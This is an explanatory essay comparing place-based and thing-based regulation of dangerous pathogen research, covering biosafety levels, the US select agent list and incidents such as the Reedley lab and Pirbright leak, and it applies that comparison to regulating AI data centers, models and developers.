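# Regulating Facilities or Artifacts: Biosafety Levels, Pathogen Lists and the Choice for AI

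## What is the difference between regulating a place and regulating a thing?

Governments can control dangerous biological research in two main ways. They can regulate the place, by setting conditions for anyone who runs a certain kind of laboratory, or the thing, by setting conditions for anyone who holds a certain pathogen. The United States does both, through systems that developed separately and overlap untidily. Lawmakers now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence, where the place would be a data center and the thing a trained model. The biological rules are decades older, so there is a record of how they have worked.

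A hybrid coronavirus made at Boston University shows how the two approaches differ. In October 2022 a team there published a study in which they put the omicron variant's spike protein, the part that juts from the virus's surface, on an older strain of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. They wanted to know why omicron made people less ill. They worked in a BSL-3 laboratory, the second strictest of four biosafety levels. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the infected mice, while omicron killed none (Gillum and Vogel 2022). Press reports accused the university of making a deadlier virus. The university replied in *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain.

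Whether any public authority had a say over the experiment depended on which of its features the rules covered. Boston regulated the building. The Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2019) require anyone who operates a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory in the city to hold a permit, which is valid for one year. The permit holder must admit inspectors, with or without notice, and the commission's executive director must approve each BSL-3 project. These rules apply to any pathogen that requires such a laboratory. According to CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review*, the university said that the commission had approved this research, but the commission went back to the scientists' application materials after the story broke.

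Regulating what is in the vial leads to a different result. With some exemptions, federal law forbids anyone to possess a select agent, a pathogen or toxin on a government list, without registering. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* includes the original SARS virus and any SARS-CoV-2 deliberately given SARS virulence genes. The Boston hybrid combined two variants of SARS-CoV-2, which is not on the list by itself, so the select agent rules did not apply.

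Rules can also attach to an institution through its funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, began examining whether the team should have sought federal review before doing work that might give a virus new abilities. Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* reports that the director said the team did not have to notify the agency, because its money had not paid for that part of the work, and added that "it is a murky world". Boston University later confirmed in *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* that it had funded the study itself. That defense works against a rule that covers only NIH-funded projects, but not against the NIH Guidelines on genetic engineering, which cover every such project at an institution that takes NIH money for any of them. The guidelines require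 the institution to have a biosafety committee, and the university's committee had approved the study.

A facility rule, such as the Boston permit, applies because someone runs a certain kind of place. An artifact rule, such as the select agent list, applies because someone holds, makes or transfers a certain thing. The NIH Guidelines are neither, since they apply to an institution because of its source of funding. In AI, entity-based rules are similar to the NIH Guidelines, but they apply to a company because of its size or its spending on AI.

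### Trigger and measure

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings someone under it, and its measure is what that person then has to do. "Regulating a place" and "regulating a thing" mainly describe the trigger. The measure is often of a different kind, so a rule triggered by a thing may impose requirements on a place.

The select agent rules are triggered by a thing, a listed pathogen or toxin. The health department's own list has 36 entries, from Ebola virus to ricin, and a list it shares with the Department of Agriculture has eight, including the anthrax bacterium. But most of the measures apply to a place. A registered laboratory's certificate covers one physical location (a room, a building or a group of buildings) and named agents and activities there. The laboratory must write a security plan based on a risk assessment of that site, lock its freezers, and escort any unvetted cleaner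 who could get near the agents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Biosafety* section also requires a plan for containment equipment and building safeguards, which the laboratory must test in a drill at least once a year. Other measures apply to people, chiefly a federal background check for everyone with access. A registered laboratory must comply with the rules for every agent on its certificate, even when it has none of that agent.

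Boston mixes the two in the other direction. Its permit requirement is based first on the kind of laboratory, but a laboratory working at BSL-2, a much more ordinary level, also needs a permit if it uses recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. Part of the duty to report accidents also depends on whether the material was a "High-Risk Agent", a category the commission bases largely on the federal list and the pathogen rankings described below.

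The best-known biosafety document in the country, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, sets out measures for four biosafety levels but no trigger that makes them mandatory. Its editors stress in the foreword that it is advisory and not intended as regulation. It gains force when other rules or grant terms refer to it. Boston requires every permit holder to follow it, the select agent rules tell registered laboratories to consider it, and some federal agencies write it into their grants.

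| Rule | Trigger | Main measures | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston permit | Running a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, or using recombinant DNA at BSL-2 or above | Annual permit, inspections, a biosafety committee with at least two outside residents | Fine, or suspension or loss of the permit |
| Select agent rules | Possessing, using or transferring a listed agent | Registration of one site, vetting of staff, security and biosafety plans | Loss of registration, and legal penalties |
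| NIH Guidelines | Taking NIH money for recombinant DNA research | Biosafety committee, containment matched to the assessed risk | Loss of that NIH money, or a duty to get prior approval for projects |
| BMBL | None of its own | Recommended practices, equipment and building features | None |

These rules leave gaps. The Congressional Research Service found in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) that there is no overarching federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent program, and that privately funded research generally falls outside federal policy and guidance. Even if the work is very dangerous, a company that studies an unlisted pathogen with its own money, in a city without a rule like Boston's, may face little regulation beyond general workplace-safety law.

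Separating trigger from measure also helps in judging complaints about a rule. Anyone who thinks the federal government should have controlled the Boston hybrid is objecting to a trigger, and a longer list would resolve the objection. If a registered laboratory has secure freezers but a faulty ventilation system, changing the list would not help, because the problem lies in the measures or their enforcement.

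The two systems differ partly because they were created to address different worries. Containment is the older system. Scientists at Fort Detrick, a US Army research center in Maryland, developed many of today's containment practices in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2017). The first edition of the BMBL followed in 1984. Its main purpose has always been to keep people from being infected by pathogens studied where they work or nearby.

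The list dates from the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. Congress was concerned about how easily someone could obtain pathogens legally for illegal purposes, so it told the health department to draw up a list and control transfers of the agents on it. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession. Everyone working with a listed agent had to register, and holders had to follow safety and security rules.

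Boston adopted its facility rule after three Boston University researchers infected themselves with tularemia, a bacterial disease, and the university did not tell the city's health commission until six months after the first two infections. The Scientist's *Boston to regulate research* quoted a lawyer for a neighborhood group who backed the new regulations because no comprehensive federal or state program covered BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. The federal committee behind the 2017 report considered whether to close this gap by bringing all institutions that use hazardous pathogens under federal oversight. Congress had passed no such law when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the issue seven years later.

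### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biosafety levels classify laboratories by the containment they provide. Pathogens are classified on a separate scale of risk groups, which also runs from one to four. The two scales are easy to confuse, and the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* calls it a misconception that a pathogen's risk group directly corresponds to a biosafety level.

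Risk groups rank pathogens. In the NIH Guidelines, Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which a treatment or vaccine may exist. Risk Group 4 agents cause disease that is likely to be serious or lethal and usually has no treatment or vaccine.

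A biosafety level is a set of working practices, equipment and building features, ranging from an open bench at BSL-1 to a sealed shell with airlocks at BSL-4 (ABSA International, *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, 2021). The institution picks the level, in consultation with the scientist in charge, after assessing both the organism and the planned experiment. The organism's risk group is only the starting point for that assessment, which the NIH Guidelines describe as "ultimately a subjective process".

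One virus can therefore belong at several levels. NIH recommends the second level for blood samples that contain HIV. A scientist who grows research quantities of HIV, or concentrates it, uses a second-level room with third-level practices and equipment. Industrial volumes call for a third-level room as well. Dengue virus, which is in Risk Group 2, can be grown in culture at the second level, but NIH recommends stricter containment for injecting it into animals. A strain that has irreversibly lost the traits that made it dangerous may qualify for less containment than its parent. The lowest level, BSL-1, is meant for organisms not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults.

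Risk groups also vary by country. The anthrax bacterium is in Risk Group 2 in some countries and Risk Group 3 in others, and Bickell uses this difference in *Behind the Biohazard Sign* to show why regulating by risk group is hard. Bickell, who works in biosafety, explains that the risk group describes the pathogen, while the biosafety level describes the facility where people may work with it.

A statute that applies to "BSL-3 laboratories" and one that applies to "holders of Risk Group 3 agents" will cover different people. HIV in industrial volumes needs a BSL-3 room, so a facility rule would cover it, but HIV is not on the select agent list. Ricin is on the list although it is a poison and infects nobody. The facility trigger is also somewhat circular, since a room usually operates at BSL-3 because somebody judged that a particular organism and procedure required it. Anthropic, which develops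 the Claude models, borrowed the biosafety vocabulary for its AI Safety Levels, so people can easily confuse the two kinds of rule in AI too.

### The same choice in AI

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights slightly each time the model predicts the next word badly. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 810 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive.

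The largest training runs need data centers, buildings that supply power and cooling to many thousands of specialized chips. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as 2.5 × 1.3. A computer's speed is the number of these it can do each second, written FLOP/s. A data center that sustained 10^20 FLOP/s would complete 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. A legislator can set a threshold for models, based on the total FLOP used in training, or for data centers, based on their speed. Existing laws use the total, with thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

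In Boston one university ran the building, owned the freezer and employed the scientists, so any duty would have fallen on it, whatever the trigger. In AI these roles often belong to different parties. A developer may rent its computing from a cloud company, which owns the data center and may know little about what its customers train there. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the same model without dealing with either company.

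A duty on large data centers would bind the cloud company. A duty on models above some threshold would bind the developer and, if it covered possession as the select agent rules do, everyone with a copy. A duty on companies that develop models would apply wherever they rented computing and whatever size of model they trained, but it would not cover outsiders who downloaded a model. Legislators have to decide which one or more of these parties should have duties.

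## How do containment levels work, and where do they fail?

American laboratories that work with infectious organisms mostly choose their precautions with the help of the BMBL, the manual that CDC and NIH publish together. Under a facility rule such as Boston's permit, the chosen biosafety level determines both which laboratories need a permit and what they have to do once they hold one. The sixth edition of the BMBL, from 2020, asks for a risk assessment of each experiment because no single document could cover every combination of risk and safeguard, according to the foreword on CDC's website.

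### From organism to biosafety level

The assessment has six steps. Scientists start with the organism: how it infects people, how small a dose can cause infection, how serious the illness is, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Next they consider the procedure, because spinning a bacterial culture in a centrifuge can put far more bacteria into the air than examining a stained slide. They then choose a biosafety level and add any further precautions the work needs. Before starting, they review the plan with a biosafety professional, a subject expert, and the institution's biosafety committee. During the work, the laboratory keeps checking that staff are competent and that the equipment works. Finally, scientists revisit the assessment regularly and change it if necessary.

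The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, uses a five-step version that shows more clearly how the organism and the procedure each affect the containment level. Staff set an initial level based on the organism's hazards, then decide the final level and any extra safeguards after reviewing the planned procedures.

Each level adds requirements to those of the level below. The table follows a summary of the fifth edition in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009), and the sixth edition keeps the same basic structure.

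| Level | Typical organisms | Practices it adds | Equipment it adds | Building features it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy people | Standard laboratory technique | None | Open bench and sink |
| BSL-2 | Cause human disease, through cuts, swallowing or splashes | Limited access, warning signs, care with needles, a biosafety manual | Coats, gloves, and a safety cabinet for work that makes splashes or airborne droplets | Autoclave (a steam sterilizer) |
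| BSL-3 | May cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Controlled access, decontamination of all waste, baseline health checks for staff | Safety cabinet for all open handling, respirators as needed | Two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, no recirculated exhaust air |
| BSL-4 | Pose a high risk of life-threatening disease through the air, or are related agents whose risk is unknown | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | Fully enclosed cabinet, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone with dedicated air, vacuum and decontamination systems |

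A safety cabinet is a partly enclosed workbench whose filters and airflow keep droplets away from the worker. BSL-2 relies mainly on this cabinet and on careful work. At BSL-3 the building becomes a second barrier. Its fans extract more air than they supply, so air leaks into the laboratory through any gap rather than out. FacilitiesNet's *Federal Publication Is a Primary Reference for Bio-Safety Standards*, a trade article on the fifth edition, notes that this airflow must not reverse even if the laboratory loses power or its exhaust fails completely. The room also needs smooth surfaces and sealed joints so that staff can decontaminate all of it.

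Laboratories handle tuberculosis bacteria at more than one containment level. The bacteria are in Risk Group 3 and spread through the air. According to the guidance in Emory University's *Mycobacterium Tuberculosis*, a laboratory can test a patient's sputum at BSL-2, as long as staff use a safety cabinet for any step that produces airborne droplets. Anyone who grows the bacteria or manipulates a culture of them needs BSL-3. A culture contains vastly more bacteria than a typical patient sample, and handling a liquid culture can send them into the air. Laboratory workers who handle the organism develop tuberculosis at three times the rate of those who do not.

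Canadian regulators reason in much the same way. The Government of Canada's *Biosafety Directive for Mycobacterium tuberculosis Complex (MTBC)* explains that many requirements at the third level exist to stop airborne spread, so diagnostic work with a Risk Group 3 pathogen can sometimes take place at a lower level. A Canadian license can spell out the reduced requirements, whereas in the United States the institution generally makes the decision.

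### Who makes laboratories follow the manual

Nobody inspects laboratories for compliance with the BMBL itself. In slides about the new edition, Jeff Potts, one of its editors, calls the CDC manual "performance-based guidelines", a term for guidance that sets goals and leaves users some choice in how to meet them.

The manual gets most of its force from federal funding. By 2009, standard federal contract language called for laboratory workers at funded institutions to be trained in the manual's procedures before entering the laboratory. An institution that breaks its grant terms can lose the grant or be refused the next one. The Congressional Research Service describes such policies as de facto mandatory, although they do not have the force of law.

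For genetic engineering, the NIH Guidelines add a review body, the institutional biosafety committee. It needs at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and scientists need its approval before starting the riskier kinds of experiment. The committee checks the containment level scientists propose and can change it. Many institutions also ask their committees to review work with natural pathogens, but the guidelines don't require it.

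The weakness of local biosafety review is that most committee members work for the institution whose projects they review. They are often colleagues of the applicants, and the institution has a financial interest in the grants. Members' knowledge of the building and the people is an advantage, but the quality of review varies widely with each institution's expertise, resources and attitudes to safety. NIH rarely sees individual decisions unless something goes wrong.

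The amount of privately funded work outside these arrangements is uncertain. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, estimated in 2023 that roughly a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. There is also no full count of high-containment laboratories. In 2022, the select agent register included 187 organizations with BSL-3 laboratories and eight with BSL-4 laboratories, but laboratories without select agents do not have to register.

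The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2013 that the United States had no national standards for designing, building or operating high-containment laboratories. The office and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, have since recommended extending federal oversight to some privately funded research. Defenders of the present system reply that more rules would raise costs and might push research to countries with weaker oversight.

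### The Reedley laboratory

The clearest case of a laboratory outside all these arrangements was in Reedley, California, a farming town of about 26,000 people. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people in lab coats, thousands of vials and about 1,000 laboratory mice, according to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab* (2023), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Some labels named diseases such as HIV, some were in code, and many vials had no label. The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada who used a false name. His companies sold COVID-19 and pregnancy tests. The site had no license for laboratory work, and several of its 32 refrigerators and freezers had failed or were failing because the power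 supply was inadequate.

Harper reported the site to the FBI, which closed its investigation about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction there. Local officials told the committee that they then spent months asking CDC for help and got it only after their congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. CDC staff visited for three days in May 2023. They used the labels to list at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis bacteria and a malaria parasite, all in Risk Groups 2 and 3. They reported no evidence of select agents but did not test any samples. When local officials offered to pay for testing, a CDC official replied that most of the material identified "would not be regulated under our authority". CDC planned to send Zhu's company letters explaining the rules on importing pathogens and holding select agents, and to put it on a watch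 list for import permits.

In July, while clearing the building under a court order, local officials reported finding a freezer labeled "Ebola" with sealed bags inside. Ebola virus is a select agent, so a real sample would have brought the site under federal law. CDC's inspectors did not recall the label, and nobody could produce a photograph of it. The officials emailed CDC but destroyed the contents before it replied the next morning. The committee concluded that nobody can now establish what had been in the freezer.

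CDC told Newsweek that it had acted "within its regulatory authorities", and Han reports in the South China Morning Post that CDC cited protocol for leaving the unlabeled samples untested. The committee answered that no law appeared to forbid such tests, and that checking a suspected select agent was well within CDC's powers. The committee seems to have the better argument on testing, because an agency whose authority depends on a list cannot tell from labels whether unlabeled vials fall under that authority. CDC's position is stronger on closing the site. Its powers covered select agents and imports, and its inspectors had found no shipping records that would prove an illegal import, though the committee later reported evidence of one.

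The town shut the laboratory down with ordinary local powers: an inspection warrant, rules on medical waste and a court order to remove a public nuisance. The federal criminal case was about fraud. After a trial in May 2026, Zhu was convicted of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. ABC30 Fresno's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) quotes the city manager, who was surprised that no charge concerned the pathogens. The court set sentencing for October 26, but the next day KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported another delay. State officials were due to remove and destroy the last materials on November 9, nearly four years after Harper saw the hose, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To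 Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

A facility rule might not have prevented this. CDC's inspectors thought the tuberculosis and coronavirus samples were patient specimens, not cultures. Laboratories can handle many such specimens at BSL-2, so a permit requirement for BSL-3 laboratories might not have covered the warehouse. A man living under a false name was also unlikely to apply for a permit. A broader permit law would have helped mainly after the discovery, because officials could have closed the site for operating without a permit, whatever was in the vials.

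The committee favored checking buyers' identities at the point of sale. Zhu's companies had bought many of their pathogens from reputable American laboratories, which had to verify a buyer's identity only for select agents. By contrast, federal law requires customers to show identification when they buy cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine. A similar requirement for pathogens would be an artifact rule, and it would place the duty on the seller, who is easier to find than a hidden laboratory.

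Reedley may not be an isolated case. Authorities have since connected it to a laboratory in a Las Vegas home, and ABC30 Fresno reported that investigators saw "concerning similarities" between the two. The committee noted that the United States has no system that would detect other such laboratories.

### Failures inside regulated buildings

Pirbright, a research site in southern England, had a government license to work with the most dangerous animal viruses. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, pigs and sheep that very rarely affects people, appeared on a farm a few miles away. The virus matched a laboratory strain from a 1967 outbreak that two organizations at the site were using: the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer that grew it in much larger quantities. After a first chemical treatment, their wastewater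 could still contain live virus as it flowed through drains to a shared plant for final treatment.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found cracked pipes, tree roots and unsealed manholes in the drains. It concluded that contaminated water had probably escaped into the soil, perhaps during that summer's heavy rain, and that construction vehicles had then carried the soil off the site. By the end of September the disease had reached eight farms.

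Pirbright already worked under Britain's highest category for animal pathogens, so it could not have been moved to a stricter level. The problem was maintenance. The institute, Merial and the agriculture department had discussed replacing the old pipes for several years, but nobody had provided the money. The department was in an awkward position because it both licensed the site and was a major customer of the institute. A cracked drain would have mattered much less if the requirements had been changed to make Merial kill all the virus before the waste left its building.

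A plant in Lanzhou, in northwest China, made livestock vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from animals and that can cause fevers and joint pain for months. According to the city's health authorities, the plant used expired disinfectant to treat the waste gas from its fermentation tanks from late July to late August 2019. Bacteria survived the treatment and escaped in the exhaust, and the wind carried them toward a veterinary research institute, where staff and students began testing positive in November. The authorities had confirmed 3,245 infections by September 2020, and that November they reported more than 6,000 positive tests.

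Fresh disinfectant would presumably have prevented the outbreak, so this was a failure of operation, but stricter equipment might also have helped. BSL-4 exhaust air passes through two fine filters in a row, which trap bacteria even if the disinfectant has expired. Filters also need regular testing, and a plant that used expired disinfectant for about a month might have neglected that too. Still, a safeguard that works without daily attention gives some protection against careless staff, which is the best argument for adding building features instead of relying on procedures.

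The SARS virus escaped from laboratories at least three times after the World Health Organization declared the 2003 epidemic contained. In Singapore, a graduate student caught it that September from samples of a different virus that had become contaminated with SARS. In Taipei, a researcher in a BSL-4 laboratory caught it in December after cleaning up a spill without full protection. Neither the student nor the researcher infected anyone else.

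The third escape, in Beijing in the spring of 2004, did spread. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in separate incidents. One, a student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. There were nine cases in all. The investigation pointed to a batch of virus that staff had moved from a high-containment room to an ordinary laboratory, believing they had killed it but without adequately checking.

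A stricter containment room would have made no difference in Beijing, because the material had already left it. Staff needed to test that the virus was dead before they relaxed the precautions. The sixth edition of the BMBL has a new appendix on inactivation and how to verify it. Monitoring staff health would also have helped, since the student traveled between Beijing and her home province while ill, before doctors recognized that she had SARS. Advice to laboratories now covers staff illness and near misses. Ellis, a biosafety specialist at CSU, told Tradeline, a trade publisher on research buildings, that non-punitive reporting of near misses at CSU had probably prevented accidents and infections.

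The researcher infected in Taipei was already working at the highest containment level but did not follow its practices. That infection is the strongest evidence against treating the level as a measure of safety. A level specifies what people and equipment are supposed to do, so an inspector who looks only at the building will miss much of what can go wrong. These cases are few and selected, so accident records are better suited for estimating how common each kind of failure is.

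### New and unlisted organisms

Defenders of containment levels argue that these failures are worth accepting because the system can deal with new organisms. The Congressional Research Service's 2024 review quotes critics who say that a list-based approach "assumes that we already know what to worry about". A biosafety level can be assigned to an organism that no list names, so a laboratory that receives an unknown virus can compare it with its relatives, consider how it might spread, and choose precautions the same day. The BSL-4 criteria explicitly include agents that are related to dangerous ones and have an unknown risk of transmission.

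SARS supports this argument. In spring 2003, within weeks of the virus's identification, the World Health Organization advised laboratories to grow it only at BSL-3. The United States did not add it to the select agent list until 2012. Likewise, the Boston University team made its hybrid coronavirus in a BSL-3 laboratory, under a city permit, although no list named the hybrid.

But the same flexibility allows people to choose too low a level. Assessing risk takes much more judgment than checking whether a pathogen is on a list, and the people doing the assessment usually want the experiment to go ahead. Higher containment is slower and more expensive, so they have a reason to prefer the lower level when the evidence is unclear. The Beijing staff made a judgment of this kind when they decided that their virus was dead.

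The White House tried to combine the two approaches in a May 2024 policy on dangerous research. The policy covered every select agent and many pathogens that NIH had ranked in the upper risk groups. For a human pathogen with no risk group, institutions were to consult the BMBL, and the policy covered the pathogen if the manual recommended BSL-3 or BSL-4. Coverage could therefore grow through containment recommendations, without a separate rule for each organism. However, the policy applied only to federally funded research, so it would not have covered a laboratory like Zhu's.

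## How does the pathogen list work, and where does it fail?

Anyone who wants to hold a select agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which CDC and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run together. CDC handles agents that threaten people, and APHIS handles those that threaten animals or plants. A laboratory that wants an agent on the two agencies' shared list can apply to either.

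### From application to renewal

A university laboratory that wants to study the plague bacterium must submit an application listing the agents, the people who will have access to them, the planned work and the rooms. It also needs security and biosafety plans for the site, and a plan for accidents and emergencies.

The FBI then checks its records on each person and, if the applicant is not a government body, on the organization. Federal law bars several groups from access, including people convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users and people in the country illegally. An approval lasts three years. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, 8,902 people had approval at the end of that year. The program refused 18 people during the year, seven because of their immigration status and six because of a conviction. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded.

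A records check finds only what is on record, so someone like the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters might well pass. The FBI concluded that the letters came from an Army scientist who worked with the bacterium legitimately, although he died before any trial.

Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. In *Catching bugs*, a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) report that laboratories must meet checklists based on the BMBL. Three former CDC officials told them in interviews that some laboratories never get through registration and others wait a long time. The program had 15 new applications under review in 2024 and approved seven, one of which dated from 2019.

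The certificate lets the laboratory acquire plague bacteria, but the program must approve each shipment in advance. It approved 231 transfers in 2024, half as many as in 2015. About a third of these came from unregistered senders, who were either importing an agent or passing on one they had found in a diagnostic sample.

Once work begins, inspectors can visit with or without notice. They made 196 inspections in 2024, of which 141 were partial checks of whatever seemed most likely to have problems. The laboratory needs approval to add a room, an agent or a new line of research. It must renew its registration every three years, which typically involves a comprehensive inspection.

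The laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release, as must hospitals and other places that have no registration. A hospital laboratory may find a listed agent in a patient's sample without breaking the law, but it must report the find to the program. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 4* page, the laboratory must submit the form within seven days, and some agents require an immediate report first. The hospital then has to register, send the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy it. The program received 1,484 reports of this kind in 2024, so American laboratories come across listed agents routinely.

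A registered laboratory with serious deficiencies can agree to a corrective action plan, under which the program monitors its progress. Otherwise, it normally has 30 days to fix the deficiencies before it risks having its registration suspended or revoked. Both departments can refer cases for fines, and possessing a listed agent without registration is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison.

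### Scale and enforcement

At the end of 2024, 230 organizations held registrations, down from 291 in 2015. Universities and colleges made up 36 percent of them, state and local government bodies 29 percent, and companies 17 percent. Just over three quarters had approval to work at BSL-3, and eight organizations could work at BSL-4.

The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. One organization began a corrective action plan, and the program referred another to APHIS investigators because of poor inventory and other records. The program concludes that most registered organizations comply. The numbers are consistent with that conclusion, but they would look similar if inspectors were reluctant to use their strongest powers.

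The longer record gives somewhat better evidence. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the program had suspended or revoked about ten registrations by 2016, when roughly 300 organizations were registered. They infer that some laboratories would behave dangerously without the program and that it has made such behavior less likely. The first inference seems sound, since inspectors did find serious violations, but the second is harder to establish because nobody has a comparable group of laboratories that held the same agents without oversight.

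Comparable figures for 2025 are scarce. In July 2026, the newest annual report on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page was still the one for 2024, published in September 2025. A narrower program summary covers the inspection reports sent to laboratories in 2025. The program issued 164, seven of them for 2024 inspections, and 12 reports on December inspections were still pending. If each inspection produced one report, inspectors made about 169 visits in 2025, compared with 196 the year before. A lapse in federal funding limited their work for 43 days that autumn.

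### Stricter and looser rules for some agents

The plague bacterium belongs to Tier 1, along with the viruses that cause Ebola, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. Tier 1 agents are those on the list that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and of mass casualties or severe economic damage. In 2010, President Obama ordered the government to create this tier. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent needs additional physical barriers and an occupational health program. It must also assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep watching for warning signs afterward. This partly addresses the risk from insiders whom a records check would miss. At the end of 2024, 119 organizations, about half of those registered, had approval for at least one Tier 1 agent.

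Some experiments need separate approval even in a registered laboratory. The program calls these restricted experiments, and there are three kinds:

- giving a listed agent resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control;
- making genetic material that codes for an exceptionally lethal listed toxin, which currently means botulinum toxin;
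- combining SARS-CoV-2 with the virulence genes of the original SARS virus, or the reverse.

The program received two such requests in 2024, both for altered forms of botulinum toxin, and approved them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a count of about ten experiments that it had prevented by late 2021. This part of the artifact rule comes closest to regulating an activity, because whether it applies depends on what the scientist intends to do with the agent.

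A scientist can also ask the program to exclude a weakened strain or a less potent version of a toxin from the rules. If the program agrees, it publishes the decision so that others can use the strain too. APHIS received only one new request in 2024, and refused it. The request concerned a weakened African swine fever virus that US government scientists had developed as a vaccine candidate.

For some toxins, the rules apply only above a certain quantity. The government sets these limits partly by modeling how much an attacker would need to poison food or air. A researcher can hold less than the limit without registering.

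CDC does not always accept low risk as grounds for an exemption. Food scientists add spores of botulism bacteria to food to test whether a preservation method is safe. One commenter asked CDC to exempt these studies, arguing that the spores were no more concentrated than in some natural foods and soils. CDC declined in its proposed rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) because the scientists possess and handle a listed organism and are not diagnosing anything.

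### The two-year review

The health department must by law review its list at least every two years. It has to consider how an agent affects human health, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines work. CDC also looks at other properties, such as how easy the agent is to produce and how long it survives in the air.

Changes from the latest review took effect on January 16, 2025. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) describes the removal of five agents: three species of *Brucella* bacteria, African horse sickness virus, and an organism that causes mildew in corn and sugarcane. Nipah virus, which can spread from person to person, moved to Tier 1. CDC puts its death rate at 40 to 100 percent. The government also doubled the amount of conotoxin, a poison from sea snails, that is exempt from regulation, to 200 milligrams.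 CDC had proposed taking the botulism bacteria out of Tier 1 but kept them there in the final rule.

Besides changes to the list, the 2024 proposal had many other provisions, such as new rules on inactivating agents and reporting discoveries. CDC (2024) left these for a separate regulation.

### Organisms that nobody has listed

The list names specific organisms, so it does not cover an unlisted organism that is just as dangerous as a listed one. The Boston team would have needed approval for a restricted experiment if its hybrid coronavirus had contained SARS virulence genes.

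Anderson-Samways and Acharya regard this as the program's main weakness. They argue that the largest biological risks come from pathogens that scientists could engineer to be more dangerous, and that a checklist of known threats cannot include these. They also found no evidence that the program tries to anticipate new risks.

The coronavirus entry is a partial answer to this argument because it covers a kind of modification, so it applies to hybrids that nobody has made yet. CDC added it in November 2021 through a rule that took effect immediately, which shows that the government can act fast when it wants to. But the entry covers only one pair of viruses, and officials had to think of that combination first.

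Other proposals to list new agents have taken longer or have not been adopted. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2015) proposed listing certain influenza strains, but at the end of 2024 the only influenza virus on the health department's list was the reconstructed 1918 pandemic virus. The Agriculture Department listed avian influenza separately because it threatens animals. The regulation that finally listed the original SARS virus, in the Federal Register (2012), gave previously unregistered laboratories until April 2013 to comply fully.

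CDC's decision on hantaviruses suggests that some omissions are reasonable. Rodents carry these viruses, which can cause severe and often fatal disease in people. In 2020 the agency asked whether it should list four of them, and in 2024 it decided not to propose doing so. It reasoned that the viruses very rarely spread between people, are hard to grow and probably require a larger dose to infect someone than it had thought. Opponents of listing also pointed out that no laboratory infections had been documented since scientists began handling the viruses in high-containment animal laboratories. In effect, they argued that existing containment was enough and that registration would mostly slow down research.

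Checklists also have advantages. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that they are clear, suit well-understood hazards and require less technical knowledge from inspectors. Because Ebola virus is on the list, nobody has to argue about whether a vial of it is dangerous enough to regulate. Even experts will disagree about the risk of a pathogen that does not yet exist, so replacing the list with case-by-case judgment would bring back the conflict of interest that weakens biosafety levels.

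### Agents in forgotten storage

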